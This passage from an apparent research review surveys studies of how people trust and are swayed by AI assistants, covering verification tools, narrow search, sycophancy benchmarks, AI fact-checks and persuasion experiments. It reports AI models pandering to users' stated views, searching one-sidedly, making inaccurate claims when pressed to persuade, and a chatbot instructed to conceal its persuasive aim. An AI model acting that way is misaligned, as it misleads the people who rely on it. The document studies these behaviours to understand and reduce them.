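An assistant's manner also affects trust. Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant, which then gave them false information. McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* that people found the information more credible when the assistant was more conversational, even for claims as extreme as ginger being more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. Trust also depends on other users' reactions. Li and Aral displayed made-up figures for the share of users who had found an answer helpful, and people trusted the answer less when the figure was between 5% and 35% than when it was between 65% and 95%.

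Liao and Sundar also tested ways to make people more careful. Participants saw a small warning icon, a button they had to click to verify the answer before continuing, an optional version of the same button, or nothing. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button, which nearly half did when it was optional. Those people may have been doubtful already, so the compulsory button is the fairer test. A bigger limitation is that the assistant's information was always false. Any loss of trust therefore counted as an improvement, and the study couldn't distinguish a button that made people more careful from one that made them suspicious of everything.

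Nahar and colleagues avoided this problem by mixing true and false answers. They gave 560 Americans nine answers each, of which three were correct, three had minor errors and three had major ones. One group saw only the answers. Another also saw the top three Google results for each question, and a third had to run a search themselves. These are the average ratings of accuracy, from 1 to 5:

| Group | Correct answers | Minor errors | Major errors |
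|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 3.98 | 3.66 | 3.01 |
| Search results supplied | 3.99 | 3.37 | 2.65 |
| Own search | 4.16 | 3.42 | 2.63 |

People who saw only the answers rated correct ones 0.32 points higher than ones with minor errors. The gap was 0.62 points among people who were also shown search results and 0.74 among those who searched for themselves. Both groups doubted false answers more, but only people who did their own search trusted correct answers more. The search results were about equally good in both groups, so Nahar and colleagues suspect that people discount evidence when an AI supplies it to support its own answer.

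The experiment tested searching under favourable conditions, since about 91% of the search results included a correct answer and the researchers left out polarising subjects such as politics and religion. A search about one city's speed limit might find nothing useful, or give both sides something to quote. Even in the experiment, people who had searched rated answers with minor errors above the midpoint of the scale. Companies may also be reluctant to show search results, because people who saw them gave the assistant a lower overall rating (3.3 compared with 3.55).

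Another approach is to show how confident the model is, but experiments on this seem to disagree. Li and Aral highlighted low-confidence text in orange and, in one version, high-confidence text in green as well. Both versions reduced trust, though it fell less when some text was green. Li and Aral conclude that showing confidence lowers trust whether the confidence is high or low, but no participant saw green without orange, so the orange could explain the whole effect.

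Spatharioti and colleagues got a more encouraging result by measuring decisions instead of trust. They asked people to choose which of two cars had more cargo space for its length. The first experiment, with 90 people, included one hard question, a comparison that GPT-3.5 tended to get wrong. Only 47% of the people using GPT-3.5 chose the right car, compared with 93% of those using an ordinary search engine, yet the two groups rated their tools as about equally reliable. The second experiment, with 120 people and the older GPT-3, coloured the numbers in some answers by confidence. On the hard question, 26% of people chose correctly when the answer was plain text, 53% when low-confidence numbers were red, and 58% when high-confidence numbers were also green. Most of the improvement came from people who asked again after seeing numbers in red.

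The two experiments are compatible, because losing trust in an answer is useful when the answer is wrong. Spatharioti and colleagues gave the model the correct measurements for everything except the first query on the hard question, so that its low-confidence warnings usually coincided with a real risk of error. If an assistant's confidence were poorly calibrated, its warnings would lead people to check the wrong sentences.

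Plain words might have the same effect as colours. *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, by Sohn, Hong and Park, reports a pilot in which adding "I'm not sure" to an answer raised the rate at which people checked its source from 30% to 70%. The pilot had six participants, so it justifies a proper experiment but little more.

### Showing the evidence beside the claim

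An assistant can also make checking easier by displaying the relevant passage. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), an interview study, includes designs where clicking a citation opens a small panel with excerpts from the page. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) applies a similar idea to data about how people use websites. When users hover over a claim, they see the steps and results behind it. In two crowdsourced experiments, links of this kind helped people judge claims more by whether the evidence supported them. The researchers caution that someone who rightly doubts a claim may still not know how to correct it.

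In Joan and Pete's thread, a panel beside "the limit saved lives" would show two yearly counts and nothing about what caused them. With an ordinary link, a reader would have to open the council's website and find the table to see that the cause was missing.

An excerpt helps less when the source itself is the problem, as it was with the Kalamazoo Beacon. The quickest way to find out who runs such a site is usually to look it up elsewhere.

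## Do people get evidence for what they already believe?

Checking every link in an answer won't show a reader what the answer left out. Suppose Rosa supports nuclear energy and Neil opposes it. Rosa asks an assistant why nuclear energy is good and posts its reply that reactors emit very little carbon and that nuclear power causes far fewer deaths than coal for the same amount of electricity. Neil asks what is wrong with nuclear energy and posts the reply that recent reactors in Europe and the US have opened years late and far over budget, and that most countries still have nowhere permanent to put spent fuel. All four statements are true, and the cited pages support them.

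Both of them could end up far too confident. Suppose eight facts matter, of which four each double the odds that building reactors is a good idea and four each halve them. Someone who starts at 50% and learns all eight stays at 50%. If Rosa starts there too but learns only the four favourable facts, her odds rise to 16 to 1, or 94%, while Neil's four unfavourable facts take him down to 6%. Their only mistake is assuming that the assistant gave them a fair sample of the facts.

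Rosa's answer could have been one-sided for three reasons. She may have worded her question to fit her belief without noticing. This is *narrow search*, in which a query that favours what the asker already believes returns evidence that favours it too. She may have wanted material for an argument and asked for one side on purpose. Or the model may have detected her view and favoured it, which is *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. Neil can't tell from her post which of these happened, but they call for different fixes. A broader answer would help Rosa if she had worded her question badly, but would annoy her if she was preparing for a debate.

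### How beliefs get into a search

*The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies with 9,906 people. First, 768 people said what they believed about six topics, such as caffeine and future crime rates, and what they would type into Google to learn more. A research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis rated which way each search term leaned. Most terms were neutral, and the share that leaned ranged from 9% for crime rates to 34% for the coronavirus's effect on the economy. The direction of the terms matched people's beliefs only loosely, with correlations from 0.13 to 0.24. The correlation was higher, at 0.34, when another 713 people each chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about.

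Only 8% of the 713 people said they had worded their search to confirm a belief, and leaving them out barely changed the correlation. In a later study the figure was 11%. Some people may do this without admitting or realizing it, but most have little reason to lie about searches on caffeine or breakfast foods.

Leung and Urminsky tested whether a slanted search changes minds by randomly giving 1,658 people one of two opposite terms to enter into Google, such as "nuclear energy is good" or "nuclear energy is bad". Because the terms were assigned randomly, the two groups should have started with similar beliefs. After searching, their beliefs differed in the direction of their terms on all six topics. The search results, rather than the wording of the terms, seem to have caused this, because another 251 people who saw identical results under different terms didn't differ in their beliefs.

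Leung and Urminsky then retested four of the topics with ChatGPT 3.5. Each of 774 people read ChatGPT's answer to one of the two opposite queries. The table gives the gap between the groups as Cohen's d, which is the difference between their average beliefs divided by the standard deviation.

| Topic | Google | ChatGPT 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear energy | 1.39 | 0.50 |
| Caffeine | 1.08 | 0.1 (probably a misprint) |
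| Bitcoin | 0.69 | not tested |
| Future gas prices | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Coronavirus and the economy | 0.50 | not tested |
| Future crime rates | 0.29 | 0.53 |

With a d of 0.50, a randomly chosen person from the "good" group would have a more favourable view than a randomly chosen person from the "bad" group about 64% of the time. With a d of 1.39, this would happen about 84% of the time.

The caffeine figure for ChatGPT can't be right if the paper's significance test is. There were about 97 people in each group, and a d of 0.1 could easily arise by chance in groups that small, yet the paper reports p < 0.001. That would need a d of at least about 0.48. Another printed figure is far too high. In one study, 674 people each named a food or drink and then saw Google results about either its benefits or its risks. The paper gives d = 1.97 for the difference in their beliefs, but its test statistic,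 t(672) = 4.51, implies

d ≈ 2t ÷ √df = 2 × 4.51 ÷ √672 ≈ 0.35

The groups' averages differed by 0.68 points, and dividing 0.68 by 1.97 also gives about 0.35, so 1.97 is probably the standard deviation printed in the wrong place. An effect of 0.35 is still a useful finding, but it is much more ordinary.

ChatGPT's answers shifted beliefs even though they mentioned the other side. For example, its answer on the benefits of caffeine warned that too much can cause insomnia and a fast heartbeat. In Chicago Booth Review's *Should AI Disagree with You?* (2026), Urminsky explains that ChatGPT would spend perhaps three paragraphs on the question as asked and then add a caveat, which wasn't enough. An answer with such a caveat would still have passed DeepTRACE's test for balance.

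Slanted searches can also change what people do. Leung and Urminsky had 346 students in the Netherlands search for either the benefits or the risks of caffeine, then offered them an energy drink to take home. Of those who had read about benefits, 52% chose the caffeinated version, compared with 36% of those who had read about risks.

### How much this matters outside the experiments

These experiments gave everyone a slanted query, but most people in the first study wrote neutral ones, so the effect of people's own wording should be much smaller. Another of the studies suggests that it is. People rated their beliefs about caffeine, searched Google in their own words, and rated their beliefs again. Each extra point of initial belief was associated with an extra 0.64 points after the search. The direction of the search term accounted for only 0.045 of those points, or about 7%. People mostly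 kept their beliefs for other reasons, one of which may be that the beliefs were already correct.

The problem could be worse in political arguments. After the US election in November 2020, people in more Republican states were more likely to search for "Trump won" than "Biden won", and the correlation with the Republican share of the vote was 0.53. But a pattern across states may not hold for individuals, and someone who searches for "Trump won" may just be following the candidate they voted for. Leung and Urminsky mostly avoided subjects on which people resist changing their minds, and Urminsky expects that many more people would try to confirm their views on hot-button issues. Narrow search might then be more common in politics but change fewer minds, because people with firm views may ignore what they find.

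The effect of a slanted query also depends on the search engine. *The Role of Search Engines in the Amplification and Suppression of LGBTIQ+* (2025) compared neutral and negative queries on LGBTIQ+ topics. Negative wording consistently changed the political leaning of the results on two smaller engines, Mojeek and Yandex, but had only a minor effect on Google and Bing. Large search engines may handle sensitive subjects more carefully than topics such as caffeine. The study would also be expected to find smaller differences than Leung and Urminsky did, because it compared negative queries with neutral ones, while they compared opposite queries.

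### Warning people or widening the results

When Leung and Urminsky asked some people to do a second search on caffeine, those people's final beliefs were at least as closely tied to their initial ones as after a single search.

Asking people to think about the opposite search worked better than the paper's summary suggests. Without this prompt, people who had searched for the benefits of caffeine rated it 1.67 points higher than people who had searched for the risks. When the researchers first asked them to imagine how the opposite search might have changed their beliefs, the gap was 0.87 points. The question cut the effect almost in half, though Leung and Urminsky stress that it didn't eliminate it. Some people may have moderated their ratings because they took the question as a hint that they should, so the real improvement could be smaller.

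People can get a broader range of information without any effort on their part. In one experiment, 793 people asked a chatbot built on ChatGPT how age affects mental abilities. Without their knowledge, it had been instructed either to give the most relevant and accurate answer or to give a balanced one with pros and cons and several perspectives. Both versions had a limit of about 250 words. People who got the balanced answer had beliefs about ageing that were 0.58 points more positive, and they found the answer just as useful and relevant. Experiments with a custom search engine gave similar results.

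Leung and Urminsky call this belief updating, but a belief can change without becoming more accurate. Many people probably expect mental abilities to decline with age, so a chatbot that has to list some advantages will make them more positive whether or not the evidence supports that. The researchers didn't compare anyone's final belief with research on ageing. Their caffeine study offers better evidence that broad results bring people's beliefs closer together. When everyone had to search for "caffeine health benefits and risks", people who started one point apart ended 0.55 points apart on average, a modest improvement from 0.64.

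An assistant can also widen the query before it searches. Leung and Urminsky noticed that an early AI version of Bing turned "nuclear energy is good" into "nuclear energy pros and cons". Urminsky says the narrow search effect disappeared on topics where Bing did this. But Bing didn't do it consistently, and the effect persisted for caffeine. Today's assistants already rewrite most queries, so they could easily do the same for Rosa and Neil. Urminsky suggests a "broaden my results" button for people who want one. In a survey of 101 people, 84% were interested in something similar, though people who express interest may not use it.

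### People show their opinions more in a chat

A chat invites full sentences, so it gives people more room to reveal an opinion than a three-word Google search does. *Generative Echo Chamber?* (Sharma, Liao and Xiao, 2024) tested whether this makes searches more slanted. In the study, 115 Americans researched a controversial topic, such as student debt or universal health care, using either an ordinary search engine or a chatbot built on a 2023 version of GPT-4. Both drew on the same balanced set of 47 documents for each topic.

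The researchers counted the queries that fitted each person's existing view, subtracted those that went against it, and divided by the total. The average was 1.5% for ordinary search and 15–16% for the chatbot, with or without source links. People made about three and a half queries each, so 15% means about half a query more for their view than against it. The slant, though real, was small, and it didn't measurably affect people's opinions or the short essays they wrote afterwards. But chatbot users favoured a new article that agreed with them over one that disagreed by a wider margin than search users did.

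A second experiment used a biased chatbot. When it agreed with the user, the slant in queries rose to 43%. One person wrote, "Tell me about the arguments in favor of sanctuary cities." When the chatbot disagreed with the user, the slant was 12%, about the same as with a neutral one. But in the essays, the surplus of sentences supporting the writer's original view fell from 35% to 16% when the chatbot disagreed, though that difference was on the edge of statistical significance.

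People barely noticed when the chatbot was biased in their favour. They rated it about as neutral as the neutral one, but recognised that the disagreeing one was biased against them. If this holds for today's products, users will complain mostly about assistants that challenge them, and companies that act on those complaints could make their assistants favour users' existing beliefs even more.

### Leading questions change the model's answer too

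The results described so far all depend on how people respond to what they read. Other researchers have changed only the wording of a question and checked whether the model still answered correctly.

Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues asked several models health questions with known answers, wording each question in three ways (*Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*, September 2025). A neutral question might be whether the drug Dupixent can treat eczema, which it can. The version leaning towards the truth said "My doctor told me" that it can and asked how it works, while the version leaning away expressed disbelief and asked the model to agree. On 27 questions about medical treatments, GPT-5 without any documents was right 85.2% of the time when the wording leaned towards the truth, 81.6% when it was neutral and 66.7% when it leaned away. The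 gap between the best and worst results is only five questions, so its size is uncertain.

The page GPT-5 was given affected its accuracy more than the wording of the question did. With one accurate page, it was right at least 96.9% of the time under every wording, but with one misleading page it was right only 47.4% of the time, even when the wording leaned towards the truth. Slanted questions may therefore reduce accuracy mainly by leading an assistant to retrieve misleading pages. The experiment did not test this, because the researchers chose the pages themselves.

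*Framing QA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, September 2026) reports a larger test, with questions from law, medicine and finance. Its nine models scored 55–62% on neutral multiple-choice questions. Scores rose to 70–90% when the question named the right answer, as in "Is this a courts question?", and were 48–62% when it named a wrong one. The wording affected larger models less. With a plain leading question, the smaller version of Meta's Llama 3.1 was right 84% of the time when the question named the right answer and 34% when it named a wrong one. For the version with nearly nine times as many parameters, the figures were 67% and 61%. All nine were open models, far smaller and older than the leading assistants of 2026, and had to answer without reasoning first, so the results are a poor guide to what Rosa would get from a current product.

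It is hard to tell whether a model that follows a leading question is being sycophantic. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) argues that models partly treat any claim in the prompt as evidence, whoever made it, and give it too much weight. If that's right, a user could attribute their own opinion to a friend and still get a slanted answer.

Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues (2026), in *Confirming Our Biases?*, tried to separate the effect of stating an opinion from the effect of asking for support. Their prompts began with a belief, such as "I personally believe that abortion is totally justified", and ended with a yes-or-no question. Some also told the model to focus on evidence that supported or challenged the belief. The prompts were balanced so that a model that ignored the belief and any such instruction would agree with the user half the time. Six models, including Claude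 Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, systematically shifted their answers to fit the prompt, even on factual questions such as whether gravity makes objects fall. A user can reasonably ask for the best evidence against gravity, but the model should still answer "yes" when asked whether gravity exists.

### How far current models lean towards the user

The best recent comparison comes from Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*. They wrote prompts about 349 factual claims, with some users sounding convinced and others doubtful, and tested 18 models. Other language models then estimated how likely the user seemed to think the claim was (v) and how likely the reply made it sound (c). For each claim, the researchers fitted the line

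ln(c ÷ (1 − c)) = α + β × ln(v ÷ (1 − v))

The Pander Score is the average β multiplied by 100. At zero, the user's opinion makes no difference to the reply. These are some of the scores from August 2026, for ordinary conversation and for prompts that set the model a task, such as writing a report:

| Model | Conversation | Task |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | +28 | +70 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash (Google) | +16 | +65 |
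| Grok 4.6 (xAI) | +14 | +34 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | +7 | +18 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 (Meta) | +5 | +17 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | +1 | +19 |

Two users might raise a claim that a model would otherwise present as 50% likely, one sounding 20% sure of it and the other 80% sure. In conversation, GLM-5.2's replies would make the claim sound about 40% likely to the first user and 60% likely to the second. When the users set a task, those figures would be about 27% and 73%. Claude Fable 5's replies would make it sound almost equally likely to both users in conversation, and about 43% and 57% likely in a task.

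The order of the models is more reliable than the exact scores. Two models wrote the prompts, and in conversation every tested model scored 8 to 22 points higher on one writer's prompts than on the other's. But all 18 models scored higher on tasks than in conversation. This matters for public arguments because "write a reply to Neil" is a task. The test left out tasks where one-sided help seemed harmless, so the higher scores don't just reflect models following instructions.

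A model can also be sycophantic without making any false statement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) lists omission as a form of sycophancy, in which the reply leaves out relevant caveats or other views because raising them would be uncomfortable. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show how this misleads even a careful reasoner. Such a person updates their belief in a hypothesis h after seeing data d by Bayes' rule:

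p(h | d) ∝ p(d | h) × p(h)

This works if d is a fair sample of the world. A sycophantic assistant instead picks examples that fit the user's current guess, h\*, so d comes from p(d | h\*). The user treats each example as new support and grows surer of the guess. Averaged over many users, beliefs stay exactly where they began. On nuclear energy, people like Rosa and people like Neil would all become more certain, while public opinion as a whole would get no closer to the truth.

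Batista and Griffiths tested this on 557 people with an old puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers are even. Over three rounds, they told GPT-5.1 their guess and got another sequence that was meant to follow the rule. Someone who guesses "increases by two" learns nothing from 8, 10, 12, but 2, 8, 14 would show that the guess is wrong. With the ordinary chatbot, 5.9% found the rule and average confidence rose by 5 points out of 100. With sequences from a random list, 29.5% found it and confidence fell by 57 points. Most people in both groups were wrong, but those who saw random sequences were more aware that they might be. A number puzzle is very different from nuclear policy, and participants had nothing at stake, but the chatbot's behaviour was similar to what Rosa experienced.

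Users' checking habits may reward assistants for giving the answers users expect. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026) sets out a mathematical model in which an assistant benefits from looking reliable. If users check surprising answers more often than expected ones, the assistant can look more reliable by tilting its answers towards what they expect. Without that habit, the model predicts that an unreliable assistant would instead exaggerate, because bold answers would make it look knowledgeable. People open few links, so the answers they do check are quite likely to be the ones they dislike.

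### When the model does the searching

Current assistants choose their own queries, so they can search narrowly on the user's behalf. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested this with small fictional worlds, each with 19 to 29 very short documents and a question with a known answer. Because the worlds were fictional, the models couldn't know the answers from training. They could run a keyword search or open a document, up to eight times in total. In some runs, the user began by suggesting a wrong answer. The table shows how far accuracy fell in these runs compared with runs without a suggestion, and how much less often the model's searches turned up any evidence against the wrong answer, both in percentage points.

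| Model | Accuracy lost | Fall in finding counter-evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 41.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 0.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −2.0 | −1.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −2.0 | −2.0 |

When the prompt contained a wrong suggestion, the two GPT-5.6 models searched narrowly, like the people in Leung and Urminsky's studies, and found the opposing evidence much less often. GLM-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 found that evidence as often as they did without the suggestion but still got more questions wrong, so they must have failed to open it or to use it. The three larger Claude models did no worse on either measure. Narrow search is therefore still a serious problem in some current systems, but it is avoidable.

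GPT-5.6 Sol did badly in this test but leaned only slightly towards users in Botas and colleagues' test, probably because that one used real-world claims, where the model's own knowledge could keep it balanced. In a fictional world, it had only what it searched for. Nuclear energy is more like the real-world claims, and Joan's local speed limit is more like the fictional world, so an assistant that treats Rosa and Neil even-handedly might still search narrowly when Joan or Pete asks. Real search engines and full-length pages could make this better or worse.

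Telling a model to look at the other side doesn't reliably help. When Xiao and Yu tried such instructions, some models opened more counter-evidence but became less accurate. In a separate test, nine of the ten models were clearly more likely to adopt the wrong answer, by 8 to 66 points, when a document supporting it was placed above one supporting the right answer. When the researchers gave the models all the evidence in full at the start, the order made no detectable difference to nine of them. A slanted query tends to put agreeable pages at the top, so having the model read more of the results before answering might help more than telling it to be balanced.

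### When one side is what the user needs

Leung and Urminsky point out that a narrow answer is often the best one, since someone who asks when the Eiffel Tower opens doesn't want to know how tall it is. Broadening the results can do harm when the added pages are worse than the ones they displace. For example, a search about where Barack Obama was born could bring in conspiracy sites for the sake of variety. *From Preference Data to Personalization* also counts false balance as a form of sycophancy, when a model hedges on a correct claim to avoid seeming dismissive of people who aren't in the conversation.

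People may also want one side of an open question. Urminsky says that if users search to win an argument with a friend, getting only supportive evidence isn't a failure, because that was their goal. Botas and colleagues likewise see nothing wrong with writing talking points for someone who has to defend school uniforms in a debate. They contrast this with a doctor who has misread a patient's symptoms and asks for a report justifying the patient's discharge. The doctor needs to know about the mistake even without having asked for a second opinion.

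An assistant can help a user argue one side without repeating the user's errors. Botas and colleagues asked two models to write a sign that included an exaggerated health statistic. Grok 4.6 repeated the number, while Claude Fable 5 wrote the sign with a figure that the research supported.

Together, Rosa's and Neil's posts could even help readers. Anyone who reads both sees some of the best evidence on each side, and two people trying to win may find facts that a short balanced summary would have missed. The benefit depends on readers seeing both posts and knowing what each person asked. They won't know what Rosa asked if she uses a private chat and pastes in only the answer.

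## Do AI-supplied facts move people towards the truth?

Rosa and Neil each posted only true facts, but each could still have misled readers. So when an experiment finds that an assistant's facts changed people's minds, it matters whether those people ended up closer to the truth. Researchers often measure this by *discernment*, which is how much more people believe true claims than false ones. A tool that makes people believe every headline 10 points more changes their beliefs without improving their discernment.

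It also matters whose mind changed. In Joan and Pete's thread, Pete is the asker, Joan is his opponent, and the people reading along are onlookers. An assistant that persuades Pete in a private chat may not change Joan's mind.

### Looking it up without an assistant

Media literacy courses tell people to look up a suspicious story. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) tested this advice in five experiments, reported in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*. Americans judged popular news articles with and without searching online, and professional fact-checkers decided which articles were true. The table shows, in percentage points, how searching changed the share of ratings that called an article true.

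| Experiment | False stories | True stories | Change in discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| New stories, separate groups | +5.7 | +7.2 | +1.5 |
| New stories, same people before and after | +7.1 | +2.1 | −5.0 |
| The same stories 3–6 months later, before and after | +6.6 | +4.7 | −1.9 |
| New Covid stories, before and after | +6.7 | +3.0 | −3.7 |
| New stories, separate groups, search compulsory | +10.7 | +15.0 | +4.3 |

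The paper stresses the first column, which shows that searching made people more likely to believe false stories every time. But searching usually made them more likely to believe true stories too. The last column subtracts one effect from the other. It is positive in the two experiments with separate groups and negative in the three that asked the same people twice. Some of these differences could be due to chance, so the safest reading is that searching made people more likely to believe stories in general and did little to help them tell true ones from false ones.

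Searching still did poorly as a way to check false stories. In the first before-and-after experiment, 17.6% of people who had correctly rejected a false story changed their answer to "true" after searching, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly believed one changed theirs to "false or misleading".

In the last experiment, Aslett and colleagues recorded what Google returned. People whose results included some unreliable news sites were more likely to believe the false story than people who hadn't searched, while people who got only very reliable sites were not. The results weren't assigned at random, so the unreliable pages may not have caused the belief, but the search terms suggest how people reached them. About 9% of searches repeated the article's headline or web address. For false articles, 77% of those searches returned at least one unreliable site in the top ten, compared with 21%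 of other searches. For an article that warned of an "engineered famine", searches containing that phrase returned an unreliable site 63% of the time, while searches for "famine" without "engineered" never did. Few reliable outlets would use the phrase, so searching for it leads to what researchers call a data void, where the only pages available repeat the story.

An assistant that rewrites the question before searching might drop the loaded word, or it might keep it.

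A smaller study, *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, found the opposite effect. After 104 people watched misleading videos and then searched the internet, their average rating of the videos' credibility fell from 2.2 to 1.9. Searching seems to help with some material, though it did not help with the new Covid stories that Aslett and colleagues used. All of these results concern the person who searches, whose position is like that of someone who asks an AI assistant.

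### When an assistant gives a verdict

*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna and colleagues, 2023) reports one of the first experiments on AI fact-checks. It had 2,159 participants, according to PsyPost's *ChatGPT fact checks can reduce trust in accurate headlines, study finds*. ChatGPT identified 90% of the false political headlines, but its fact-checks did not significantly improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones, whereas fact-checks written by humans did.

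This seems to be because people believed ChatGPT when it was wrong. They believed true headlines less when it called them false, and false headlines more when it was unsure. He, Horne and Nevo (2026) report in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* that it called only 15% of true headlines true. An assistant that flags nearly every headline as doubtful will catch most false ones, but it can't help people tell true headlines from false ones.

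Later assistants gave better verdicts and had better effects. *@Grok Is This True?* includes a preregistered survey experiment in which 1,592 Americans saw fact-checks from AI models. Their beliefs became more accurate, by about as much as in earlier studies of professional fact-checking, though the comparison is loose because those studies used different claims and different people. Participants read fact-checks that someone else had obtained, much as an onlooker would.

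Democrats and Republicans responded differently to a fact-check when they knew it came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity. Rand, announcing the results, added that trust in Grok was highly polarised. Republicans presumably moved more, since it is mostly Republicans who choose Grok. If so, a correct verdict from Grok will persuade some onlookers less than it should because it carries Grok's name.

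He and colleagues tested political slant more directly, by building two fact-checking chatbots on GPT-5.1. The left-leaning one could search only left-leaning news sites, such as the Guardian and Mother Jones, and had instructions to convey left-leaning principles. The right-leaning one used outlets such as Fox News and Breitbart. Both also had to cite a fact-checking site if they could. In two experiments with 705 Americans, each person rated their trust in eight political headlines from 1 to 5, questioned a bot about each headline, and rated it again. In the first experiment everyone used both bots, and in the second they picked one. These are the average changes in trust:

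| Headline and verdict | Both bots | Chosen bot |
|---|---|---|
| True headline, bot said true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True headline, bot said false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False headline, bot said false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False headline, bot said true | +0.45 | +0.27 |

People moved towards a bot's verdict even when its politics were far from theirs. The only clear effect of political distance was that trust rose less when a true headline was bad for the person's own side and the bot seemed to belong to the other side. Given the choice, though, 89% of liberals picked the left-leaning bot and 64% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one.

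This seems to conflict with the split over Grok. One possible reason is that participants had only a short list of outlets to judge the two bots by, whereas Grok has a public reputation. People may react to that reputation more than to any slant in the answer.

For a true headline, a wrong verdict did as much damage as a right one did good. Using the figures from the first experiment, and ignoring cases where the bot said "unverifiable", the average effect on trust in a true headline is

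0.93 × (share of right verdicts) − 0.96 × (share of wrong verdicts)

A bot that is right 90% of the time raises trust by 0.74 on average, compared with only 0.17 for one that is right 60% of the time. A bot that is right less than about 51% of the time does harm. When a bot endorsed a false headline, people moved about half as far as they did after a correct verdict, or less.

The bots judged between 80% and 91% of headlines correctly, depending on the bot and the type of headline. The test favoured the bots, because all the false headlines came from fact-checking sites, which the bots had instructions to cite. No group rated the headlines twice without using a bot, so some people may have changed their rating because the bot had just given them an obvious answer. Everyone had to ask the bot at least one question before rating a headline again.

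### More facts, and less accurate ones

Pete may want help winning the argument rather than a verdict. The largest study of AI models as persuaders is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models instructed to persuade them of a particular position. The researchers measured how far people's agreement with that position rose on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had no such conversation.

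They also gave the models different strategies, such as telling stories or appealing to the person's moral values. Concentrating on facts and evidence worked best. It moved people 10.6 points, 27% more than a model told only to be as persuasive as it could, which moved them 8.3 points. Appealing to moral values did worse than giving the model no strategy.

But the models' claims became less accurate when they had to supply more facts. The table shows the share of claims that a fact-checking model rated as accurate. Its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample.

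| Model | Told to use facts | Other strategies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (March 2025 version) | 62% | 78% |
| GPT-4.5, earlier experiment | 56% | 70% |
| GPT-4.5, later experiment | 72% | 82% |

GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to use facts, and fewer than 10 otherwise. A person who talked to the fact-heavy version heard about 16 accurate claims and 9 or 10 inaccurate ones, compared with at most 8 accurate and 2 inaccurate from the other version. That is about twice as many accurate claims and more than four times as many inaccurate ones.

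Persuasion seems to have depended on how many claims the model made, rather than on the false ones. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Across all the conditions, the number of inaccurate claims didn't predict persuasion once Hackenburg and colleagues accounted for the total number of claims. When they told one model to make up information, its accuracy fell a little further but it became no more persuasive. Inaccurate claims probably appear because a model has only so many solid facts about a given housing policy, and uses weaker ones when it has to produce 25.

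The listener can't check 25 claims during a nine-minute conversation, so each one counts as a small reason to agree, whether or not it is true. Links affect trust in a similar way. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) supports the idea that the volume of claims is what matters. It reports that the AI lost its advantage over human experts when the researchers limited its throughput. Human persuaders who made more checkable claims were also more persuasive.

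Newer models probably make fewer false claims than GPT-4o did, which would weaken the trade-off but not remove the advantage of making many claims. The study measured support for a policy, so it can't show whether people moved towards the truth overall. The models argued for both left-wing and right-wing positions, and a method that works for both can't be bringing everyone closer to the right answer.

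### When people know what the facts are for

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, reused the fact-heavy instructions with a newer model, gpt-5.6-terra. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults chatted with it about one of 60 policies, chosen because people had been fairly easy to persuade on them. The chatbot was the same for everyone, but the information shown around it differed:

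| What people saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's position |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 points |
| A label saying the content was AI-generated | 13.1 points |
| The same label, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 points |

The plain label made no difference, probably because at least 98% of people knew they were talking to an AI even without it. The full disclosure halved the effect. It quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its goal.

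Volume can't be the whole mechanism, because the same chatbot, making the same kind of case, persuaded people half as much once they knew that it had chosen its facts to persuade them. When people don't know how the facts were chosen, a list of them works partly because readers take it for a fair sample, the mistake that made Rosa and Neil overconfident. People who saw the instructions argued back more and rated the conversation as more manipulative, but they didn't leave sooner, and they wrote slightly more messages than people who saw no label.

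The disclosure combined the aim, the method and the order to conceal, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr can't say which of these mattered or whether people discounted the facts by the right amount. A warning like this would presumably weaken a sound argument as well as a bad one. Still, the study suggests an easy step for Pete. If he pastes in an answer to "give me the best case that the speed limit failed", he could paste in the question too.

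### Arguing people out of conspiracy theories, and into them

Because most conspiracy theories are false, they offer a better test of whether people move towards the truth. Rand reports that in earlier work, short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20%, and that the effect lasted more than two months. The model did this mainly by answering the specific evidence each person gave.

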